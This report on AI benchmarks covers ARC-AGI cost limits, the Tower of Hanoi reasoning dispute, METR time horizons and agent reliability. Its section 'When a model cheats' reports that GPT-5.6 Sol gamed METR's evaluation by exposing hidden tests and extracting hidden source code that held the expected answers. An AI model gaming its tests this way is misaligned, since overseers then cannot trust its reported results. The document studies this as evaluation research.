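Tufa Labs reported that the model did better when left to improvise than when given hand-made tools. The team attributed its gains to better base models and to using images as well as text. ARC Prize's account does not include scores with and without the tools, so the size of the effect is unknown. The finding is consistent with forge's best run, which had all the extra machinery switched off. Reki's entry fits this pattern less clearly because it includes fixed rules that steer exploratory clicks towards small, rare-coloured shapes and away from kinds of object that have never responded.

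Forge also found that results on the public games predicted leaderboard scores poorly. This suggests one way hand-made tools could do harm. Builders can develop them only on public games, so the tools may rely on assumptions that are false in the hidden games. The Duke University harness, which worked on one game and failed on another, may have had the same problem.

The Duck discards the oldest messages when the conversation grows too long, although OpenAI blamed the same practice for part of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. However, The Duck's model can save what it has learned in Python variables, which can outlast the messages where it worked them out. A model that fits on contest hardware may also have little choice but to discard messages, since it can handle only a limited amount of text at once.

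Submissions for the 2026 contest closed on 2 November, and ARC Prize scheduled the results for 4 December. Searches that day found no announcement of the winners, so the 24% from 2025 remains the latest official result on ARC-AGI-2.

### What the commercial models spend

Commercial models are subject to few of the contest's restrictions, and ARC Prize publishes their costs. The table lists their scores beside NVARC's, although the systems were not all tested on the same puzzles.

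| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Puzzle set | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | NVARC | 24% | Fully private | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | Semi-private | $0.81 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | Semi-private | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's harness | 54% | Semi-private | About $31 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 in Poetiq's harness | 75% | Public | Under $8 |
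| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Over 90% | Probably semi-private | "Negligible" |

The start-up Poetiq builds software around other companies' models. Its harness is a refinement loop, a program that improves a candidate solution step by step using some signal of how good it is. ARC puzzles suit this approach because a model can check whether a proposed rule reproduces every example pair and revise it if it doesn't. More money buys more rounds, but with diminishing returns. Poetiq's harness raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% for about $30 more per puzzle, or roughly $130 for each additional puzzle solved.

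The first four rows of the table show roughly how much the score rose with spending in late 2025. Cost per puzzle went from $0.20 to $31, a little over seven doublings, and the score rose by 30 points, or about four points per doubling. At that rate, getting from 54% to 85% would have taken seven or eight more doublings and cost over $5,000 per puzzle. This is only an extrapolation, and it mixes two puzzle sets. Sol passed 85% about seven months later at a cost that Alberto called negligible, and the improvement came from better models rather than higher spending.

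### Why Chollet counts the cost

Chollet's case for a budget goes back to *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which proposed a new definition of general intelligence. He and his colleagues now summarize it as the ability to learn new skills efficiently and to solve new problems that nobody designed or trained the system for. Skill at a single task is poor evidence of this ability, because a programmer may have written the solution into the system, or the system may have practised the task an enormous number of times. It may also have tried everything. As Case and Danger put it, with unlimited resources even a program with no intelligence could solve any task by brute force.

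Suppose that an ARC puzzle's rule is a chain of *n* steps, each chosen from 100 basic operations such as "rotate" or "fill the enclosed area". There are 100ⁿ possible chains, and a program can check each one automatically against the example pairs. At a million checks per second, it could try every chain of five steps in under three hours, solving the puzzle without any insight. The same search for chains of ten steps would take about three million years, so a solver that gets the answer in two minutes must have a good idea of where to look. The score alone can't distinguish the two solvers on the shorter puzzle, but with a limit on resources only the better one passes.

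On this view, the budget is part of what the test measures, so removing it would change the test. And 42 cents is not an unreasonable amount, since a person paid $11 an hour earns about that much in 2.3 minutes, the median time people spent on a puzzle.

The argument is weaker on which resource to count. Chollet's definition concerns learning, so the natural measure would be how much experience a system needs to master something new. The contest measures computing during the test, and the two can differ widely. The rules did not count NVARC's practice on synthetic puzzles or the training of the open model it started from. Vakde's focus on how much a system learns per example is closer to the definition. He excludes large language models and heavy use of synthetic puzzles from his comparisons, and on those terms he considers ARC far from solved.

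ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency by counting actions, which doesn't capture how much a run costs. GPT-6 Astra took few actions, but at maximum effort its runs cost about $300 to $500 per game, depending on the harness.

### The gap that remains

One objection to Chollet is that the contest bans the strongest models, so the 24% figure describes only small offline systems. The evidence supports this objection. In January 2026, Chollet and his colleagues already described the remaining accuracy gap on ARC-AGI-2 as mainly an engineering problem, and Sol's result in July supported that view.

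The difference in puzzle sets could explain some of the gap between 24% and 90%. Some semi-private puzzles may have leaked, and commercial models have probably seen a lot of ARC material in training. Chollet and his colleagues believe this helps the models, though they can't say by how much. But the contest entrants also deliberately trained on large amounts of ARC material, so practice on similar puzzles can't be the main difference. A leak would have to be very large to explain a gap of more than 60 points.

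The second part of the reply is that the price of any given ability keeps falling, so a gap defined by a budget will close without any new discovery. Chollet and his colleagues disagreed, writing that closing the efficiency gap would take new scientific ideas. Poetiq's results suggest that they underestimated ordinary progress. In December 2025 the company raised its score from 54% at about $31 per puzzle to 75% at under $8 by switching to a newer model and adjusting its prompt and code, though the 75% score came from the public set.

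Sol's result would be stronger evidence if its description gave a number instead of "negligible". *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks*, in The Decoder, gives Sol's price as $30 per million output tokens. At that price, 42 cents per puzzle buys at most 14,000 output tokens, and somewhat fewer after paying for the input. Whether this is enough depends on how many tokens a model uses to reason, which varies enormously. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. At Sol's price, the first would cost a fraction of a cent and the second just over $4. Sol may already solve 85% of the puzzles for less than the contest allows, but the published description isn't enough to tell. A company's price also isn't the same as the cost of renting a contest machine, since it may include a profit or a subsidy.

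Progress has been slower among systems eligible for the contest. Between NVARC's win and Case and Danger's combination, the best result rose from 24% to about 32%, though part of that rise may come from a change of leaderboard. Entrants depend on models that other people release, which are improving. Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, close to the contest's target, but the model may not fit on the contest's hardware.

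As of 2026, AI can solve new puzzles of this kind, so the low contest scores are not a robust gap. The claim that it cannot solve them for 42 cents each is doubtful and may already be false. The remaining limit is on ability per dollar for systems that anyone can download and run offline. Before the 2026 results, the best published score for such a system within the contest's budget was under a third of the puzzles.

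## Long exact procedures: the Tower of Hanoi dispute

The rules of the Tower of Hanoi fit in three sentences, and many programming textbooks give the solution. Unlike an ARC puzzle, where the hard part is finding the rule, the Tower of Hanoi is hard because the solver must carry out hundreds or thousands of moves without a mistake. In June 2025 researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models, which write out their thinking at length before they answer, stopped solving the puzzle altogether once it passed a modest size. *The Guardian* and *The Wall Street Journal* covered the finding as a warning about AI reasoning, and critics replied the same month that the experiment was at fault. The critics were right about some of Apple's puzzles but mostly wrong about why the models failed at the Tower of Hanoi.

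### Apple's experiment

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of *n* disks on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move the largest disk, the player must first move all the others to the second peg, and afterwards move them back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 127 for seven disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

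Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, the player swaps *n* red and *n* blue checkers along a line by sliding and jumping, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is also present. In Blocks World, the player restacks blocks into a given arrangement. Researchers can make these puzzles larger without changing the rules, and the puzzles are less likely than published maths tests to have leaked into training data.

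The main models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without its thinking mode, and two DeepSeek models, R1, which thinks before answering, and V3, which doesn't. The researchers added OpenAI's o3-mini for the tests of final accuracy. Each model had 25 attempts at every puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt and no tools. A program simulated the moves in each answer, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong. A solution with more moves than necessary still counted as correct.

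On small puzzles, the plain models did at least as well as the thinking models and used fewer tokens. The thinking models did better on medium-sized ones, and both kinds scored zero beyond some size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the thinking models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and R1 succeeded in 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks and none with nine. The models failed much earlier on other puzzles, at four checkers a side in Checker Jumping (24 moves) and three pairs in River Crossing (11 moves).

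Two more results suggested that the length of the answer did not fully explain the failures. The models' reasoning got longer as the puzzle grew, until about the point where accuracy collapsed, and then got shorter, although most attempts had tokens to spare. When the prompt contained an algorithm for solving the puzzle, the models still failed at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

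### The critics' objections

The best-known reply is Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), drafted mostly by Claude Opus. Its strongest point is that the models scored zero on some River Crossing puzzles that have no solution. Apple kept the boat at three seats while adding pairs, and three seats are too few for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues removed those sizes from a revised version of their paper, and added that the models were already failing at three pairs, a size that does have a solution.

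Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of tokens. Writing one Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, so the full answer takes about 2,550 tokens for eight disks, 40,950 for twelve and 81,910 for thirteen. The objection holds from thirteen disks up, and Apple dropped everything above twelve. It doesn't hold at eight, where the token budget is about 25 times the length of the answer. An earlier version of Lawsen's reply assumed that models rewrite the whole list of moves after every step, which would have used up the budget at about seven disks, where the collapse began. He withdrew the assumption after readers pointed out that models don't work that way.

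He then argued that models stop early because they expect the answer to be too long. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This behaviour is common enough that *Lost in Context* (2026) uses a Tower of Hanoi prompt to measure what it calls "context anxiety". But stopping early can't explain most of the failures Apple recorded, because a list that merely breaks off contains no wrong move. With ten disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 100 of 1,023, and with eight disks at around move 40 or 50 of 255. Apple also kept only answers in the requested format, which probably excluded many of the abbreviated ones.

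The objection about Blocks World is harder to settle. Lawsen quotes Apple's prompt as asking for the "minimum sequence of moves", and finding the shortest solution is far harder than finding any solution. Apple's program accepted any valid solution, so a model that followed the prompt would have done unnecessary work. The prompt in Apple's revised paper doesn't contain the word "minimum", although the paper still describes the puzzle's aim as finding the shortest solution.

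Another criticism was that supplying the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi could not help, because models already know it. Shojaee and colleagues answered by repeating the test with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again saw no improvement. But the algorithm they supplied for that puzzle is a search procedure in which the model tries every possible move and backs up from dead ends, so it still has to find the solution. The Hanoi algorithm is a better test, because following it produces the right moves in order.

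Finally, Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, rather than the moves themselves. He reports "very high accuracy" with under 5,000 tokens per answer, but admits that he ran too few trials for firm statistics. The result shows that the models knew how to solve the puzzle, but not whether they could carry out the solution, which is what Apple had asked.

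### What a corrected test found

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, changing what critics had objected to. For River Crossing, they used only versions with a solution. The size of these puzzles was a poor guide to their difficulty. Gemini easily handled 100 pairs with a four-seat boat, which takes up to 200 crossings. It had the most trouble with four and five pairs in a three-seat boat, where few solutions exist and each needs exact planning.

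To test the model on the Tower of Hanoi without requiring long answers, researchers gave it the current position of the disks, asked for only the next few moves, and started the next request from the resulting position. The model still failed from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, trouble started at four disks. The pair mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

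The test covered one model, with ten attempts at each size, and the researchers had to read Apple's success rates off its published charts. Still, it directly addressed the objection about output limits by showing that long answers were not the main reason for the failures at eight disks.

### How small errors compound

A model can get every rule right and still fail a long procedure. If it makes each move correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent and uncorrected, its chance of completing *L* moves without a mistake is *p*ᴸ. The shortest ten-disk solution takes 1,023 moves, so an even chance of completing it without a mistake requires *p* to be 0.5 to the power 1/1,023, or about 99.93%. That is roughly one error in 1,500 moves.

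| Disks | Moves | Perfect run at 99% per move | At 99.9% | At 99.99% | Accuracy needed for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% | 97.8% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% | 99.73% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% | 99.93% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Practically 0 | 1.7% | 66% | 99.98% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 | 99.99993% |

The table shows why success falls abruptly as disks are added. A model with a constant 99.9% accuracy per move succeeds 60% of the time with nine disks and under 2% of the time with twelve. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that real algorithmic reasoning should decline gradually as a puzzle grows, while an abrupt fall suggests pattern matching. That test can't work for the Tower of Hanoi, because the solution doubles in length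 with every disk. The paper includes the formula that predicts the abrupt fall.

Some of Apple's numbers fit the formula well. R1's 18.2% success rate on the eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves, corresponds to about 99.3% accuracy per move. At that accuracy, it would solve the nine-disk puzzle 3.3% of the time and fail all 25 attempts more than 40% of the time, so R1's failure to solve it needs no special explanation.

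Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether random token choice caused the collapse by setting R1's temperature to zero, so that it always took its most probable next token. R1 still collapsed, one disk earlier than before. This shows that random choice wasn't the cause, but errors can compound without it, because the attempt still fails if the most probable token is wrong anywhere in a list of 255 moves.

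Compounding errors explain only part of the failures. With a constant error rate, the first mistake should come at about the same point however many disks there are. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got past move 100 with ten disks but made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve. Either its accuracy per move fell as the puzzle grew, or it approached larger puzzles differently, which would fit the drop in thinking. Compounding also doesn't explain failures on short puzzles. At 99% accuracy per move, a model would finish a 24-move Checker Jumping solution 79% of the time, so a collapse there suggests that the models couldn't work out the solution.

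Each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a model has to halve its error rate per move to handle one more disk equally reliably. Going from eight disks to twenty requires an error rate about 4,000 times lower, which would be hard to achieve through better training alone.

### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) corrected errors without trying to lower the model's error rate. Their system completed all 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk puzzle using gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model with no thinking mode.

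The system requests one move at a time from the model. Each request contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model returns one move and the resulting position. Software repeats the request until one answer is three votes ahead of every other, then passes the new position to the next request, so the model never sees the rest of the history.

Suppose the model is right with probability *p* and all its wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case. If the winner must lead by *k* votes, the right answer wins with probability

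1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

At 99.9% accuracy per answer, which is about what gpt-4.1-mini achieved in its shorter replies, this gives the following results.

| Lead required (*k*) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of a perfect million-move run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a single answer) | 1 in 1,000 | Practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 99.9% |

Voting overcomes compounding errors because the required lead in votes grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. A run a thousand times longer has about a thousand times as many chances to go wrong, but at this accuracy, requiring a lead one vote larger offsets the added risk. The total computation therefore grows a little faster than the length of the task.

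Voting helps only if the pieces are small. At 99.9% accuracy per move, a model would effectively never produce a correct list of a million moves, so a vote among complete lists would have no right answer to choose. Meyerson and colleagues show that the cost rises exponentially with the number of moves in each piece, since two attempts at a long piece rarely match exactly. For voting to work, the right answer has to come up more often than any particular wrong one, and the simple vote among a hundred solutions discussed earlier did not meet that condition.

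Errors also have to be fairly independent, because a vote can't correct a mistake the model makes every time. In two runs over the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, gpt-4.1-mini got no move wrong both times. In the full run, however, move 10,241 took 18 votes. The position lists each peg's disks from the bottom up, and in several answers the model read the list the wrong way round and treated disk 14 as the top of a peg when the top disk was disk 2. To limit such shared mistakes, the software discarded any reply that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Replies over about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, often because the model kept re-examining the same position.

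The designers decided that one move should be one step, chose how to write down the position, and picked the required lead after a trial run in which they already knew the right answers. They also wrote a format check specific to this puzzle, which rejected any position that didn't contain disks 1 to 20 exactly once. Most importantly, they supplied the strategy, which the model only had to apply to one position at a time. If the last move wasn't of the smallest disk, the model moves the smallest disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

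Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this. They wanted to test execution separately from what they call insight, and they note that models usually propose this same strategy when nobody gives them one. In an early experiment, they let the model decide how to break up multiplication problems with long numbers. With voting, gpt-4.1-mini scored 100% on five-digit numbers and 95% on six-digit ones. This is a step towards a system that needs less help, though these problems are much shorter than a million-move Tower of Hanoi.

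The strategy may also explain why splitting up the same puzzle didn't help Dellibarda Varela and colleagues. They too restated the position in each request, but they don't seem to have supplied a strategy or the previous move. Without those, the model has to work out from the position alone which stage of the solution it has reached. Apple did give the model an algorithm, but it was recursive, so following it meant keeping track of a stack of unfinished steps. Meyerson and colleagues' strategy requires remembering only the last move. With it, the error rate per move hardly changed as they added disks, which suggests that the models in Apple's test had been losing track of the position.

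### Models with code, and the models of 2026

A code interpreter makes voting unnecessary, since a few lines of code can print every move correctly. Shojaee and colleagues deliberately ruled out tools. They compared the test to a maths exam in which students must integrate by hand, because the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether they understand. They also asked how a model that can't reliably follow steps on its own could be expected to write complex code.

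Tests of later models have answered that question. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) used a different task, in which the chain of reasoning can be made as deep as the tester likes and a guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right. At a depth of 255, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol were almost perfect with tools and had negligible accuracy without them. Small open-weight models showed the same contrast. At the greater depths, a 30-billion-parameter reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3 was near chance without tools and nearly perfect with them. A model can evidently write code for a long procedure that it can't carry out in its own text.

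The same experiment is the best evidence that the limitation persisted beyond the models of 2025. Stronger models did better on short chains, but their accuracy still fell sharply as the chains grew. Utsho and colleagues tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle, including the Tower of Hanoi, and also report sudden drops in accuracy beyond a certain size, often of more than 50%. The models included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which OpenAI and Google have since replaced. Nobody seems to have published results for the strongest models of late 2026 on the Tower of Hanoi without tools, so the number of disks at which they would fail is unknown. At ten tokens per move, a solution for more than 16 disks is too long even for a model that can handle a million tokens at once.

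### What is left of the original claim

| Apple's claim | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models fail River Crossing with six or more pairs | Artifact: the puzzles had no solution |
| Models fail the Tower of Hanoi with 13 or more disks | Artifact at Apple's token limit: the answer didn't fit |
| Models fail River Crossing with few pairs | Reduced: Gemini 2.5 Pro solved most versions and struggled with four and five pairs |
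| Models fail the Tower of Hanoi with about 8 to 12 disks | Real for the 2025 models alone; probably still true at some larger size |
| A supplied algorithm doesn't help | True of Apple's version; a simpler rule, single steps and voting reached 20 disks |

The claim about the model alone holds in a narrow form. Any model that makes occasional mistakes and doesn't catch them will fail a procedure that is long enough. The same is true of people, and Shojaee and colleagues didn't test people on their puzzles. Their results show that the models of 2025 were unreliable at long exact work, but not that there is a general barrier to reasoning.

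The claim about models with general tools is false for this puzzle and for any other procedure that a short program can carry out. The decomposed system matters for procedures that code can't handle, where each step takes some judgement about language. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether important problems of that kind can always be split into steps small enough to vote on. The Tower of Hanoi is an unusually favourable case because each step has one right move, so any two correct answers are identical. Two competent replies to a customer's complaint would rarely match word for word, so the software would need a way to recognise equivalent answers before counting votes.

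## Long tasks done reliably

Most long jobs are messier than the Tower of Hanoi. Someone repairing a fault in a large program has to find the cause, try a fix, read the error that follows and sometimes start again. Models have improved very quickly at such work. In 2023 GPT-4 had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and by spring 2026 the best model had an even chance on tasks that take a person 16 hours. AI can therefore now do long tasks, but the evidence suggests that it does not do them dependably.

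### How METR turns test results into hours

These figures come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, METR fixes the success rate that counts as reliable and finds how long tasks can get before the model drops below it.

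METR measures the length of a task by timing people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow attempt changes little. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that these people come to each task with little background, so a two-hour task would take a new hire two hours, but someone who already knew the project might finish much sooner.

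METR then chooses a scaffold for the model, using a small separate set of tasks, and has the model attempt each task in the main set six times. Software scores the attempts. The last step, which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also describes, is to fit a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

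where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success, meaning the number of successes per failure, are then (*h*/*t*)^β.

For example, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A success rate of 80% means four successes per failure, so (289/27)^β = 4, which gives a β of about 0.585. The same curve gives the task length for any other success rate.

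| Success rate | Successes per failure | Task length for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 4 | 27 min |
| 90% | 9 | About 7 min |
| 95% | 19 | About 2 min |
| 99% | 99 | About 7 seconds |

With this β, doubling the length of a task divides the odds of success by 1.5. Success falls from 90% to 50% only when tasks become more than 40 times longer, so a high success rate requires much shorter tasks.

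The last rows show what the formula implies, and METR doesn't publish them. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all very short, and the result would be sensitive to faults in the tests. If 1% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99%. Even the 7-minute figure is uncertain. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on METR's tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In that analysis, difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a model's success rate is nearly the same across that range. A small change in the success rate would therefore change the estimated 90% horizon a lot.

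### The 50% and 80% horizons over time

The 50% figure gets most of the attention. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph requiring only 50% success does not address reliable performance at all. The 80% horizon partly answers this objection, and it has grown too. The forum user tdo (2025) collected the earlier figures in *tdko's Shortform*, and the writer Ramez Naam gives the latest one, about four hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

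| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (December 2025) | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (May 2026) | At least 16 h | About 4 h | At least 4 |

The dates are when METR published the results. METR tested Mythos Preview on a larger set of tasks than the other three models, so its row is only roughly comparable. During 2025 the 50% horizon tripled while the 80% horizon grew by a third, so models seemed to be learning to do longer tasks without becoming more dependable. Less than five months later, Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was close to Opus 4.5's 50% horizon. In December 2025, probably no model could do a four-hour task four times out of five, but that soon changed, so no particular task length looks like a lasting limit.

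The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is harder to interpret. Some gap is inevitable, because success falls as tasks get longer and reaches 80% before it reaches 50%. A wide gap also doesn't prove that a model is erratic. If a model always solves certain tasks and never solves others, and human time is an imperfect guide to which ones it can solve, its success rate will decline gradually with length. Its 80% horizon will then be far shorter than its 50% horizon, even though its result on any given task never changes.

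METR's data suggest that this accounts for much of the gap. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% horizon falls in the middle of that range, but it had anything like even odds only on the last third of the tasks. To find out how dependable a model is, one has to run each task repeatedly and look at its results separately.

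### Too few long tasks

METR had trouble measuring the longest horizons. To estimate a model's horizon, it needs some tasks that the model solves and some that it doesn't, and by 2026 the strongest models were solving most of its tasks. In January, METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only 5 of those 31, and the lengths of the others are estimates.

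On the new set of tasks, GPT-5's 50% horizon was 55% longer and that of one version of GPT-4 was 57% shorter, although neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 days on the new ones. METR attributes the difference mainly to the choice of tasks and to random variation between runs.

The results for the best models are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, which quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy." For Mythos Preview the interval was 8.5 to 55 hours, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* adds that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. As of mid-August, it had still not published a time horizon for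 GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next round of evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the round added tasks that take people far longer than those in the original set, along with more open-ended ones. The article reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, while models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement.

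### When a model cheats

Because long tasks are scarce, the result also depends heavily on how METR scores a few suspicious runs. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. Software flags possible cases, several people review them, and METR normally marks confirmed cheating as failure.

In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same basic scaffold. In one task, Sol put code into its intermediate submissions that exposed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

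- about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours;
- 71 hours if METR discards the runs with cheating, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours;
- over 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, which is more than four doublings. At the pace METR has measured since 2023, that much progress takes about twenty months. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

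Every way of scoring a cheated run can bias the result. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Models may well cheat most on tasks they can't solve honestly, in which case discarding cheated runs removes failures and inflates the result. Discarding them also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. Counting the run as a failure can understate ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it had not found a shortcut. METR notes that the wording of the prompt and the task affects how often models cheat, so better instructions might give a more accurate score.

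The best method depends on the question. Someone who wants to know what Sol could do at its best would want the tasks rerun with the loopholes closed. For someone who wants to know whether Sol does the work it is given, a cheated run is a failure, and 11.3 hours is the most relevant of the three figures. METR relied on other evidence instead, including benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, and judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. OpenAI had the right to approve the report before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

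### Running the same task again

The most thorough study of repeated runs is by a Princeton group, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They borrowed their approach from aviation, nuclear power and other fields in which an average success rate is not enough to certify a system, and divided reliability into four parts:

- consistency, or whether the agent does the same thing when it repeats a task;
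- robustness, or whether it copes with reworded instructions, failing tools and changed data formats;
- predictability, or whether its stated confidence matches its results;
- safety, or how often it breaks rules and how much harm follows.

Their measure of consistent outcomes captures a difference that accuracy misses. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts at a task, it scores (2*p* − 1)² on that task, and its final score is the average over all tasks. An agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half scores 1, while an agent that solves every task half of the time scores 0. Both are 50% accurate, but a user could learn which tasks to give the first agent and could never fully trust the second with any. On METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5's pattern of thirds would give it a score of at least two-thirds.

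Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, the general-assistant benchmark on which Starace found large scaffold effects, and tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service and has the agent change bookings and issue refunds. Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. They then reworded the instructions five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, changed the data formats and asked the agent how confident it was in its answer.

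Accuracy rose substantially over those two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks that they had solved in another run. They handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the same request was reworded. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways of approaching a task. Recent models were clearly better at matching their confidence to their average success rate and at following rules.

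The overall score probably makes progress look slower than it was. It gives equal weight to consistency, robustness and predictability, and two-thirds of the consistency score measures whether the agent took similar steps and used similar resources each time. An agent that reaches the right answer by a different route on each attempt therefore loses points. Most models were also close to the maximum on two of the three robustness measures, so those had little room to rise. Only a ninth of the overall score measures whether the agent succeeds or fails consistently. That part matters most to someone handing over a job, and it remained low for every model tested.

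Faults in the benchmark don't explain the inconsistency. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, and Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Accuracy was higher on those 26 than on the full set. Agents' confidence also matched their results better, because a faulty answer key makes a correct and confident agent look overconfident. Consistency didn't reliably improve.

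Models now make fewer fatal errors on tasks of a given length, but they are still about as unpredictable as before on tasks near the edge of their ability. This is compatible with METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which attributes the growth of time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. "Reliability" there means getting through a task without a fatal error, so improvement shows up as higher accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure the reliability that remains after accounting for accuracy.

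Late 2026 models were also unreliable in everyday work. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* summarizes TechCrunch's report on ShellBench, a test with emails, calendars, receipts and phishing attempts. The OpenClaw Foundation built the test with researchers from several other organisations, and they ran each task three times. GPT-6 Astra scored best but passed all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks.

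### Success rates on longer tasks

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, studied how repeated success changes with task length. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them by how long each would take a person, from under five minutes to over two hours. Ten models attempted every task three times in each of two scaffolds, for a total of 23,392 completed runs. In the plain scaffold, the average success rate was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium, 50.5% on long and 52.1% on very long tasks.

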